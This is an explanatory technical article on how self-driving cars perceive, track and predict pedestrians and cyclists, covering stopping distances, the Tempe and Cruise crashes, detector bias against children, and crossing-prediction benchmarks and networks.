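# Predicting pedestrians and cyclists in self-driving cars: rare movements and overcaution near crosswalks

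## The task: seeing, predicting and braking for people on foot and on bicycles

Self-driving cars share the street with pedestrians, cyclists, and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. Traffic engineers call these people vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them. Pedestrians make up 23% of the 1.19 million road deaths worldwide each year, a share that *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) takes from the World Health Organization. A self-driving car has to keep clear of vulnerable road users using only sensor data and software, while still making progress down the street.

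Most of the difficulty is present in an ordinary scene where a pedestrian stands at the kerb of a street with no traffic light as a self-driving car approaches at 25 mph. The pedestrian may be letting the car go by, waiting for a bus, or about to step out, and the software has a few seconds to work out which. A cyclist near the edge of the lane poses a similar problem because they may keep straight or swerve around a pothole.

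### From sensor data to the brakes

Engineers have traditionally split the work into stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes. First, perception turns the raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. Prediction then estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses these estimates to choose a path and speed for the car, and a control layer converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

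Perception has to determine whether the object at the kerb is a person or a signpost and, if it is a person, how far away they are and whether they are moving. Many cars combine several sensors for this. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance and provide three-dimensional geometry, cameras provide information about what things mean, such as the colour of a traffic light, and radar tracks velocity and works through rain and fog that obscure a camera's view. Prediction might then give a 90% chance that the person stays put and a 10% chance that they walk into the road. The planner can use these probabilities to choose whether to hold speed, ease off or brake.

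Separate stages are easier to debug and to replace one at a time, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out two problems with them. Developers may tune perception to score well on detection tests that have little to do with planning, and each stage can discard information the next one needs. For example, if perception passes on only a box labelled "pedestrian" with a speed of zero, the prediction stage doesn't receive the information that the person has just looked over a shoulder at the traffic.

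Newer systems therefore merge the stages into one network, or a few large ones, and train them together. Training adjusts every part of the network to reduce the error in the final driving decision, so the perception part learns to keep information that helps the car drive. Guan and colleagues treat a research network called UniAD as the turning point because it organised detection, tracking, prediction and planning around the final plan. Developers call this approach "end-to-end". Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says the term describes a way of training and that a network trained end-to-end can still contain modules.

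Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for unusual scenes. Both feed a single decoder. In the slides for Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, that decoder outputs both the car's driving actions and its predictions of other road users. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as simpler and more monolithic, though Understanding AI suspects that the real differences are smaller than the marketing suggests.

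The older terms perception, prediction and planning remain useful however the software is built. A car that hits a pedestrian either failed to detect the person, incorrectly predicted what the person would do, or responded badly to the information it had.

### Wanting to cross, crossing, and taking a path

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) distinguishes "intention" from "crossing", terms that researchers have often used interchangeably. Crossing means walking across the road in front of the car, which anyone watching the video can confirm, while an intention is a wish or plan to get to the other side, which no camera can record. Someone may want to cross for a full minute and not do so because there is no gap in traffic.

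In PIE, a collection of dashcam video from Toronto, many more pedestrians seemed to want to cross than went on to cross in front of the car. Human viewers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. By Rasouli and Kotseruba's count, the averaged votes were a clear "yes" for 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians, or 70%. Of the 1,781 pedestrians in the set used for predicting actions, only 499, or 28%, went on to cross in front of the car. Part of the gap exists because the viewers counted a wish to cross anywhere, including behind the car. But a car that braked for everyone who seemed to want to cross would still have braked for many people who were going to wait.

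People also step into the road without intending to cross it. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of a person at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. The step matters for avoiding a collision, and the motive matters only as a clue to what the person will do next.

*Agreeing to Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) found that pedestrians who turn to look at the traffic often want to cross but don't always do so. People were less likely to cross where there was no marked crossing or signal. Where no signal held the traffic back, those who crossed mostly did so after the driver had slowed or stopped. A self-driving car therefore has to account for its own behaviour when it predicts whether someone will cross.

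Crossing prediction means estimating the probability that a given pedestrian will cross in front of the car within a stated time. A trajectory forecast is more detailed. It is a set of possible paths, each with a probability. For a person at the kerb, it might contain one path that stays on the pavement, one that goes straight across the road and one that cuts diagonally towards a shop. The planner needs this detail because a crossing is only dangerous if the person and the car reach the same spot at the same time. A pedestrian who sets off when the car is 80 metres away will cross in front of it safely.

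### How much warning a car needs

A car travels some distance before its brakes take hold and some more while it slows down. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay between the event and the start of braking, and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is proportional to speed and the second to its square, so a modest increase in speed adds a lot to the stopping distance. The example here uses an assumed t of 0.5 seconds and a = 7 m/s². For comparison, *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a delay of 0.277 seconds from sensor to command in a student-built driverless racing car, and gives 0.6 to 0.7 seconds as typical for human drivers. The deceleration is about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes as close to the limit on a good dry road.

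A pedestrian who steps off the kerb 2 metres from the car's path, walking at an assumed ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s, reaches that path in about 1.4 seconds.

| Car's speed | Distance before braking starts | Distance while braking | Total to stop | Distance at full speed while the pedestrian walks 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m | 16 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 7.8 m | 17.5 m | 25.3 m | 22 m |

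At 25 mph, reacting to the pedestrian's first step is just enough to avoid hitting them. If the car is more than 14.5 metres away when the foot leaves the kerb, it can stop. If it is less than 16 metres away, it reaches the crossing point before the pedestrian does. These ranges overlap, so at least one applies at any distance.

At 35 mph, the car needs 25 metres to stop, and it can get past the pedestrian in time only if it is closer than 22 metres. Between those distances it can do neither, however well it responds once the pedestrian steps out. A car 22.4 metres away that brakes as hard as the example allows is still doing about 14 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. It could avoid the collision only by having driven slower or started braking earlier. Braking a fifth of a second earlier would be enough in this example, but the car would have to act on a prediction, because the pedestrian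 would still be standing on the pavement.

The arithmetic treats the car as a point and the walking speed as constant, and both simplifications make a collision look easier to avoid than it is. A car 5 metres long must also get its rear bumper past the pedestrian, which opens a gap at 25 mph (from about 11 to 14.5 metres) and widens the one at 35 mph to about 8 metres. People also speed up. *Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) allows for pedestrians walking at 1.6 m/s, and at that pace the small margin at 25 mph disappears even if the car is treated as a point. A quicker system or grippier tyres would narrow the gap. Its growth with speed is therefore a more useful result than its exact width, which depends heavily on these assumptions.

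The calculation is different for a cyclist riding ahead of the car, because the car only has to slow to the cyclist's speed. For example, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, one metre to the side of the car's path, might swerve into it at a sideways speed of 1.4 m/s. A car doing 25 mph uses up just under 6 metres of the gap between them before it has slowed to 5 m/s. But the cyclist reaches the car's path in only 0.7 seconds, and the car closes about 4.4 metres in that time. So even at 25 mph, a car that waits for the swerve to begin will react too late at some distances.

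All this assumes emergency braking, which is undesirable as a routine response to people at the kerb. Braking at 0.2 g, which *VLM-VPI* says passengers barely notice, gives a stopping distance of about 37 metres at 25 mph and 70 metres at 35 mph. To stop that gently before a pedestrian enters its path, the car would have to start responding about two seconds before the pedestrian's first step at 25 mph and three seconds before it at 35 mph. Vinkestijn and You arrive at a similar figure from human drivers. A surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h, so they want crossings predicted two to four seconds ahead. Motion that early is a weak predictor of crossing. In PIE, 38% of the people who later crossed were moving towards the road four seconds before the event, compared with 30% of those who didn't cross.

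### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to predict or react to a person who enters the car's path. The best-documented miss is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The technology is long out of date, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published an almost second-by-second record of what each stage of the system was doing.

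The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. By the formula above, the car needed about 38 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds at that speed, so the radar detected her in plenty of time. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change of label erased the record of her earlier movement, and without it the software treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. At 1.9 seconds before impact, the last moment when hard braking would have worked, the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the lane to the left. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

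Even then the car did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking, during which the system would check the hazard or the human operator would take over. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car manoeuvre violently for hazards that weren't there. With people, a false alarm is a reaction to someone who would not have entered the car's path. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's looking at a phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed.

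Delays far shorter than Uber's pause can also determine whether a car hits someone. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a later crash in which another car struck a pedestrian in full view of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, and the taxi then hit the same person. The taxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, but it sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before contact.

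A car that braked at the least sign of movement would often stop needlessly, because the base rate is low. The base rate is how often people step out among all comparable encounters, before considering any cues from the particular person. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pedestrians at the kerb step out in front of the car, and that a predictor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented and generous. The car brakes correctly for 19 people and misses one. It also brakes for 49 people who would not have stepped out, so more than two-thirds of its braking is needless. Each needless stop delays the passengers and makes their ride less comfortable, and a hard one can cause a rear-end collision.

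The remaining misses are unlikely to involve typical pedestrians. They tend to come from what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together account for much of the danger. The woman in Tempe was one such case. She was on foot with a bicycle beside her, and she was far from a crosswalk. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians in such places. The more a fleet drives, the more often it meets rare situations. Waymo, which had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, says that its cars deal with one-in-a-million events every week.

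A car can err by braking for people who stay where they are or by not braking for people who step out. Making it brake more readily reduces the second mistake but increases the first. Only better prediction or a lower speed on the approach reduces both.

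## Detecting and tracking people and reading their posture

A camera gives the perception software a grid of coloured pixels, and a lidar gives it a three-dimensional cloud of points. The pixels and points aren't labelled, so the software has to find each person, work out whether they are walking or riding, and track them over time before it can predict what they will do.

### From raw data to a track

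The first step is detection, in which a neural network trained on labelled street scenes draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A box drawn on a camera image is flat, while one drawn around lidar points gives the object's position and size in metres.

Developers choose a score below which the software ignores a box. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight camera detectors on street images from 31 European cities. One of them, a small general-purpose network called YOLOv12-S, missed 6% of pedestrians when every box was kept and 62% when only boxes scoring at least 0.75 were kept. With a lower threshold, the software detects more people but also mistakes more signposts and shadows for people.

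A tracker then links the boxes across frames. It estimates where each tracked person will be in the next frame, perhaps a tenth of a second later, and matches that position to the closest plausible new box. It may start a new track for any box left unmatched. If no box matches an existing track, the tracker continues that track along its estimated course for a few frames before ending it.

The track gives a reliable estimate of the person's velocity only after several frames. Suppose each box is off by about 10 cm at random along the direction of travel. A speed calculated from two frames 0.1 seconds apart is then off by about √2 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.4 m/s, which is about walking speed. Fitting a line through five frames reduces the error to about 0.3 m/s, and ten frames reduce it to about 0.1 m/s. But a line fitted over the last second underestimates the speed of someone who has just set off,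 because they were standing still for most of that second.

A walking person's heading is the direction of their velocity. Someone standing still has no such direction, so the software has to judge from their appearance which way they are facing.

### What each sensor adds at night and at a distance

Cameras capture the most detail but need outside light, while lidar supplies its own. *TriLICT* (Zhang, Sier and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to mark which pixels of a scene show pedestrians and scored them on how well the marked area overlapped the true one. At night, the overlap was 49.0% for a camera-only network and 74.3% for one that also received lidar images. During the day, adding lidar made no difference to the average score across classes.

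Adding a second sensor can also make performance worse. In *UP-Fuse* (2026), three camera-lidar networks were trained only on daytime scenes and then tested at night. They scored 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower than their lidar-only versions because they had learned to rely on the camera. A network that estimated how reliable the camera was in each part of the scene avoided this loss.

Lidar gets far fewer points from distant objects. In an example from *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026), a car 14 metres away returns about 2,000 points and a car 63 metres away returns 39. A pedestrian is a much smaller target than a car. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same 187,544 labelled objects and recorded which detectors found each object.

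| Which detector found the object | Cars | Pedestrians | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| Only the camera detector | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Only the lidar detector | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Neither detector | 23% | 37% | 46% |

The lidar detector found 49% of the pedestrians, and the two detectors together found 63%. Across all object types, the share that neither detector found rose from 5% within 10 metres to 58% beyond 50 metres. These figures probably overstate how many people a car would miss. The recordings come from a fairly coarse 32-beam lidar, and a detected box counted only if it overlapped the true one by at least 30% when seen from above. An error of 40 cm is enough to fail that test for a pedestrian's box 0.7 metres square.

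Radar has the longest range, which Beuck and colleagues put at 250 metres or more. They note that it also measures speed directly, from the frequency shift of the returning signal. In one dataset they review, adding radar to lidar raised the score for night-time detection beyond 75 metres, from 0.464 to 0.550, but lowered accuracy in heavy rain.

Radar works less well on pedestrians than on vehicles because people reflect it weakly. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) describes a trial at an intersection in Colorado Springs where roadside radar picked up vehicles 400 metres away but misclassified vulnerable road users. The two lidars in the trial reached only about 100 and 120 metres but detected those users better. Radar also measures only the part of a person's speed that is directed towards or away from the sensor, so it measures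 only 0.2 m/s for someone 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side who walks straight across at 1.4 m/s.

Some robotaxis use all three types of sensor. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system and says that they cover up to 500 metres around the car, though the car may not be able to recognise a pedestrian at that distance. The system also has short-range lidars, which Waymo (2026) says measure distances to centimetre accuracy when the car is close to vulnerable road users.

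### Reading posture

A box shows where a person is but little about what they are doing, so the software also estimates the positions of their joints and facial features, called keypoints. The images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used have 17 keypoints per person: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. A keypoint network takes the part of the image inside the box and outputs coordinates for each keypoint, often with a score for how visible it is.

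Simple geometry then turns the points into a description of posture. Khoshkdahan and colleagues treated a person as walking if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs were more than 10 degrees apart. Over several frames, the same joints show the person's gait, including whether their stride shortens as they near the kerb. A forward lean moves the shoulders ahead of the hips, which can happen before a foot leaves the ground. The nose, eyes and ears show where the head is pointing and whether the person has looked towards the traffic. Head direction is often the hardest to read, because the eyes were out of view for about half of the pedestrians in the European images.

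Keypoints on a flat image shift when the camera's angle changes, even if the person hasn't moved. Three-dimensional keypoints avoid this problem and use the same coordinates as the person's path. *Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 3D keypoints at Waymo with about two million training examples. The network used two seconds of movement and posture to classify whether the pedestrian was crossing at that moment and to predict their path over the next four seconds.

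Adding keypoints raised the accuracy of the crossing judgement only slightly, from 95.9% to 96.3%. Extra training exercises helped more. In the main one, the network had to restore the order of a pose sequence that the researchers had cut into pieces and shuffled. Accuracy then reached 98.0%, and the share of "crossing" judgements that were wrong fell from 10.7% to 5.8%. The error in the pedestrian's position after four seconds, measured on the best of six forecasts, was 0.64 metres, compared with 0.70 metres for a network that used no keypoints.

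These averages include many easy cases, and posture matters most in the hard ones. One pedestrian in the road had bent down to pick something up. Adding keypoints lowered the network's estimate of the chance that this person was crossing from 52% to 20%, which removed a false alarm. Another pedestrian had just stopped waving and begun to turn towards the road. Here keypoints raised the estimate from 29% to 61%, which gave an earlier warning. But the network was estimating whether people were already crossing, which is easier than predicting whether someone on the pavement will cross.

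Later work has extended the method. *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (Galaaoui, Valle and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that recover the body's joints and its whole surface from lidar. In *Context-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction with Evidence Accumulation for Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Azarmi (2025) first trained a pose estimation model on synthetic scenes so that it would work better in unfamiliar places.

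*Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) used 2D keypoints to sort pedestrians' gestures into "stop", "go", "thank or greet" and "no gesture". The software was right 87% of the time, and the position and speed of the hands were especially useful. This accuracy figure doesn't measure how much recognizing a gesture improves a forecast of what the person does next.

### Cyclists and their arm signals

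Perception systems usually draw one box around a bicycle and its rider. The two move together, and a cyclist is faster than someone on foot, can't step sideways and needs some distance to turn. If the detector reports a pedestrian and a bicycle separately, the tracker may create two tracks, one of them for a person apparently running at 5 m/s. Someone pushing a bicycle causes the opposite problem, because a single "cyclist" box leads the software to predict that the person will move as if riding.

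The rider's keypoints are still useful inside the shared box because they show arm signals. The software finds the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and a classifier uses their arrangement to decide whether the rider is signalling. *Intention Recognition of Pedestrians and Cyclists by 2D Pose Estimation* (2019) introduced a dataset of 40,218 frames for this task. Its labels give the direction of the turn from the car's viewpoint. When a cyclist rides towards the car and signals a right turn, the label is "left" because the cyclist will move to the left of the image.

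The recordings are much simpler than city traffic. Four people rode around a university campus with instructions to signal when required, and one of them contributed roughly ten times as many signals as another. Most clips show a single cyclist and no pedestrians. Good results on these clips would be weak evidence that a system can recognize a signal from a rider in a crowded bike lane who holds out an arm for half a second. A system also can't assume that a cyclist who doesn't signal will go straight, since many turn or swerve without signaling.

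### Who the detectors miss

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of detection across groups of people. The researchers tested eight camera detectors, four general-purpose and four designed for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four datasets. They labelled 20,115 people in the images as adults or children. To make the labels reliable, they included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them.

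On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and every one missed significantly more children than adults. Better detectors missed fewer adults and fewer children, but the relative gap between the two groups could be larger. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. At night, the average miss rates rose to 37.7% for adults and 63.2% for children, though the figure for children is based on only about 70 of them.

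Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because children are small. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If a detector can pick out an adult 1.75 metres tall from 70 metres away, it can pick out a child 1 metre tall only from 40 metres. At 25 mph, that 30-metre difference means 2.7 seconds less warning. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a set of thermal-camera images, calculates that a child of this height appears only 16.5 pixels tall in one of the cameras at the distance needed for emergency braking at 100 km/h. Size may not explain the whole gap, however, because Li, Chen and colleagues did not compare children with adults who appeared equally tall. The detectors' training images may also have included few children.

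The detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned people and 29.7% of dark-skinned people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three of the general-purpose detectors had significant gaps of 2 to 4 percentage points, but they missed more of the light-skinned people. At night the average gap grew to 3.2 points in the same direction, but it was still not significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found slightly lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence for a gap by skin tone is therefore much weaker than for a gap by age. The detectors missed women 3.4 points more often than men at night and about equally often by day.

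Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how posture affects detection, using 194,909 pedestrians. Detectors missed people whose legs were together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. These gaps remained among people who appeared large in the image, so distance doesn't explain them. The gaps matter at crossings because someone waiting at the kerb often has their legs together, and someone crossing is usually side-on to the car.

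Both studies tested camera detectors on single images, so they don't establish how large the gaps are in a car that also has lidar and radar. Lidar should reduce the effect of darkness. It is less likely to remove the effect of size, because a 1-metre child with an adult's proportions has about a third of the surface area of a 1.75-metre adult and so returns fewer points. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, notes that lidar detectors often do worse on small objects such as pedestrians for this reason. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern across object types but did not separate children from adults. It is plausible that the gap between age groups is smaller in cars with several types of sensor, but these tests don't show that.

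Clothing can also matter. Auto Świat's *Założył odblaski i "zniknął" dla aut. Nawet nie próbowały hamować* reports that most cars did not brake in time when the German motoring club ADAC tested emergency braking with a child in a reflective jacket who ran out from behind a parked car. The cars had driver assistance, and such cars generally have fewer sensors than a robotaxi.

A car that detects all pedestrians equally well may still treat them unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) finds that a language model making the driving decisions can reproduce human drivers' racial and gender biases in choosing whom to yield to.

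### How an early error reaches the prediction

A detector that misses someone in one frame may find them in the next, so a 44% miss rate for children more often means that the car starts tracking a child late than that it never sees the child. If a tracker receives ten frames a second, needs three detections in a row to accept a new person, and misses are independent between frames, the average miss rates from Li, Chen and colleagues imply that it would take about 0.5 seconds to accept an adult and 1.1 seconds to accept a child. A car at 25 mph travels about 6 metres in the extra time. Real misses tend to come in runs, because the pose and lighting that caused one miss are still there in the next frame, so some people would wait much longer to be accepted.

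The predictor then needs a history of the person's movement. Waymo's keypoint network used two seconds, in which a pedestrian walks 2.8 metres. If tracking starts as the person steps off a kerb 2 metres from the car's path, they reach that path before the two seconds are up. The predictor has to work from a shorter record, when its velocity estimate is least reliable and the record shows little of the person's gait.

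If a person's class label keeps changing, the tracker can also lose their earlier positions, even if the car detected them long before, as happened in the Tempe crash. To prevent this, the tracker can keep the positions when the label changes. It can also pass on its uncertainty about the label, for example as a 70% chance of a pedestrian and a 30% chance of a cyclist.

Even when a track is steady, its errors carry over into the forecast. Waymo's forecasts were off by 0.64 metres after four seconds when the bounding boxes came from its own perception software, and by 0.44 metres on a public dataset where people had drawn the boxes. Li, Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisier boxes. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different scenes, but the forecasts were more accurate on the public dataset even though it lacked the road maps that the network could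 use on Waymo's data.

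## Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Once the software has a track for someone at the kerb and an estimate of their posture, it can calculate the probability that they will walk out in front of the car. Research teams used to choose their own clips and warning times for testing these predictions, so it was hard to tell which method worked best. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) set a common test, and most later work has followed it.

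### The standard test

The predictor receives 16 consecutive frames of dashcam video, about half a second at 30 frames a second, and outputs the probability that a particular pedestrian will cross in front of the car. The last of these frames comes one to two seconds before an event, an interval called the time to event. If the person crosses, the event is the frame in which they start. Otherwise, researchers use the last frame in which the person is visible (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025, *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments*).

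Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross is easier when an event is known to be one or two seconds away. A car on the road doesn't have that information, so it has to repeat the estimate continually for everyone near the kerb, including people who will stand there for another minute.

Most of the clips come from two public datasets. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced the behaviour labels for the older one, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving). JAAD has 346 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, from several places in North America and Europe. Annotators drew boxes around 2,786 pedestrians and labelled the behaviour of 686 of them, such as walking, looking at the traffic or gesturing. Researchers report results separately for these 686, called JAAD-behaviour, and for JAAD-all, which adds the bystanders. JAAD has no speed readings for the car,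 only labels such as "moving slow" and "decelerating".

The other dataset, PIE, is the set of Toronto recordings mentioned earlier. It has more than six hours of video filmed in clear daylight. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* lists 1,842 pedestrians, of whom 519 crossed in front of the car. The labels cover each person's actions frame by frame, the viewers' judgments of who wanted to cross, and the nearby traffic lights and crosswalks. PIE also includes the car's exact speed from its onboard diagnostics.

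A smaller third dataset, PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent), records how human drivers' estimates of a pedestrian's intention change during a clip, and includes the drivers' written reasons. Fewer researchers use it as their main test.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. In PIE, 72% of the pedestrians did not cross, so a program that always answered "no" would be 72% accurate but miss every crossing. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) counts 490 crossers among the 2,580 people in JAAD-all, where the same program would be 81% accurate.

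Researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines two other measures. Suppose that 28 of 100 pedestrians cross and that a predictor flags 30 people, 21 of whom are crossers. Its precision, the share of flagged people who cross, is 21/30, or 70%. Its recall, the share of crossers that it flags, is 21/28, or 75%. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.72

The predictor's accuracy is 84%, and both scores are typical of a good result on PIE. But it wrongly flags 9 of the 72 people who don't cross, or one in eight. If only 20 of every 1,000 people at the kerb cross, it would correctly flag 15 of them and wrongly flag about 120 others.

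F1 can also mislead when most people cross. In JAAD-behaviour, 402 of 648 pedestrians cross, so predicting that everyone will cross gives an F1 of 0.77. When Li, Zhong and Müller gave their network only the pedestrians' bounding boxes, it predicted crossing for 96% of the pedestrians in that dataset who crossed and for nearly as large a share of those who didn't. Its F1 was still 0.75.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, reveals this kind of failure. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The boxes-only network scored 0.48. AUC doesn't depend on the share of people who cross or on the probability at which the car would react. But it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, 30% of the people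 given a 30% chance of crossing do cross.

### Inside one network

Kotseruba and colleagues proposed a network called PCPA along with their benchmark, and researchers still use it for comparison. It has four inputs.

| Input | What PCPA receives for each frame |
|---|---|
| Box | Four numbers giving the corners of the box around the pedestrian |
| Pose | 36 numbers giving the horizontal and vertical positions of 18 keypoints |
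| Local image | A crop showing the pedestrian and their immediate surroundings |
| Car speed | One number |

A separate encoder summarises each input. The boxes, pose and speed each go through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that processes the frames in order and updates a running summary after each one. The image crops go through a 3D convolutional network, which applies learned filters across space and time together, so it can detect movement as well as shape.

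PCPA then uses attention to weight the frames. If *h*₁ to *h*₁₆ are the GRU's summaries after each frame, the network calculates a score *s* for each and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The combined summary is the weighted sum Σₜ αₜhₜ. A frame in which the person turns their shoulders might receive a large weight, and a blurred frame might receive a small one. A second attention step weights the four inputs in a similar way. The last layer reduces the result to one number, *z*, and the probability of crossing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A *z* of 0 gives 50%, and a *z* of 2 gives 88%.

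During training, the software compares this probability with what the person did and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It usually gives more weight to errors on the rarer outcome, because otherwise the network could keep the total error low by rarely predicting a crossing.

PCPA takes 39 milliseconds per prediction, during which a car at 25 mph travels less than half a metre. In the results that Li, Zhong and Müller collected, it had an accuracy of 87%, an AUC of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.78 on PIE. On JAAD-behaviour, its F1 was only 0.63, lower than the F1 from predicting that every pedestrian would cross.

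### From recurrent networks to transformers

The earliest networks for the JAAD dataset classified a single frame. Recurrent networks such as PCPA also use movement across frames, but information from early frames can fade as each new frame updates the network's running summary. A transformer avoids this by using attention to compare all the frames at once.

In *CAPformer* (2021), Lorenzo, Alonso and colleagues built what they believed was the first transformer for this task. Its F1 on PIE was nearly 0.78, against 0.77 for PCPA. The gap was wider when both networks used only bounding boxes and images, at 0.75 against 0.72. The transformers in *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (2021) used only bounding boxes and scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Cropped images and poses evidently contributed less than their size and computing demands suggested.

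Scores have continued to rise. Li, Zhong and Müller list accuracies of up to 94% on PIE, so the best network makes fewer than half as many errors as PCPA. Their own transformer scored 90% on PIE and 74% on JAAD-behaviour, with about one-thirtieth as many parameters as PCPA. It receives short descriptions, such as "looking at the car", "red light" and "crosswalk present", instead of images. These descriptions came from the datasets' human annotators. A car would have to produce them with its own perception software, whose errors would lower the scores.

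Some published figures are also hard to reconcile. MTMGN, a network in the same comparison, has 90% accuracy, 95% precision and 90% recall on PIE. These figures are consistent only if about two-thirds of the test samples are positive, but fewer than a third of PIE's pedestrians cross. MTMGN's developers may have counted "not crossing" as the positive outcome, in which case its F1 of 0.92 can't be compared with the others.

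Newer network designs don't always predict crossing better. Cangut and Alver (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Pedestrian Intention Prediction Models for Collision Warning at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, trained three networks on JAAD and PIE, then tuned and tested them on PSI with a warning time of half a second to one second. A recurrent network that also used the movements of people within five metres had an F1 of 84.6%, compared with 84.1% for a recurrent network without the neighbours and 83.4% for a transformer. Differences this small could come from chance in training, and the kinds of error may be more useful to compare. The recurrent network with neighbours had a precision of 85% and a recall of 84%. The one without them had a precision of 80% and a recall of 89%, so it caught more of the pedestrians who crossed but gave more false alarms.

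Wu, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESIA*, go further and label everyone in the scene together. Each possible set of labels has an "energy", and the software searches for the set with the lowest total:

E = Σᵢ Φ(yᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ Ψ(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here *yᵢ* is the label for person *i*, either crossing or not crossing. Φ is the penalty for giving that person the label, based on their own appearance and movement, and Ψ is the penalty for a combination of labels for two people who may influence each other. Similar terms connect each person to the traffic scene. Suppose two people stand side by side, with crossing probabilities of 90% and 40%. Considering each person alone, the software would label the first as crossing and the second as not crossing. Switching the second person to "crossing" raises their individual penalty from −ln 0.6 = 0.51 to −ln 0.4 = 0.92, an increase of 0.41. If the penalty for giving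 the two people different labels is more than 0.41, the software labels both as crossing. This could improve predictions for groups, but an error about one person could also cause an error about the other.

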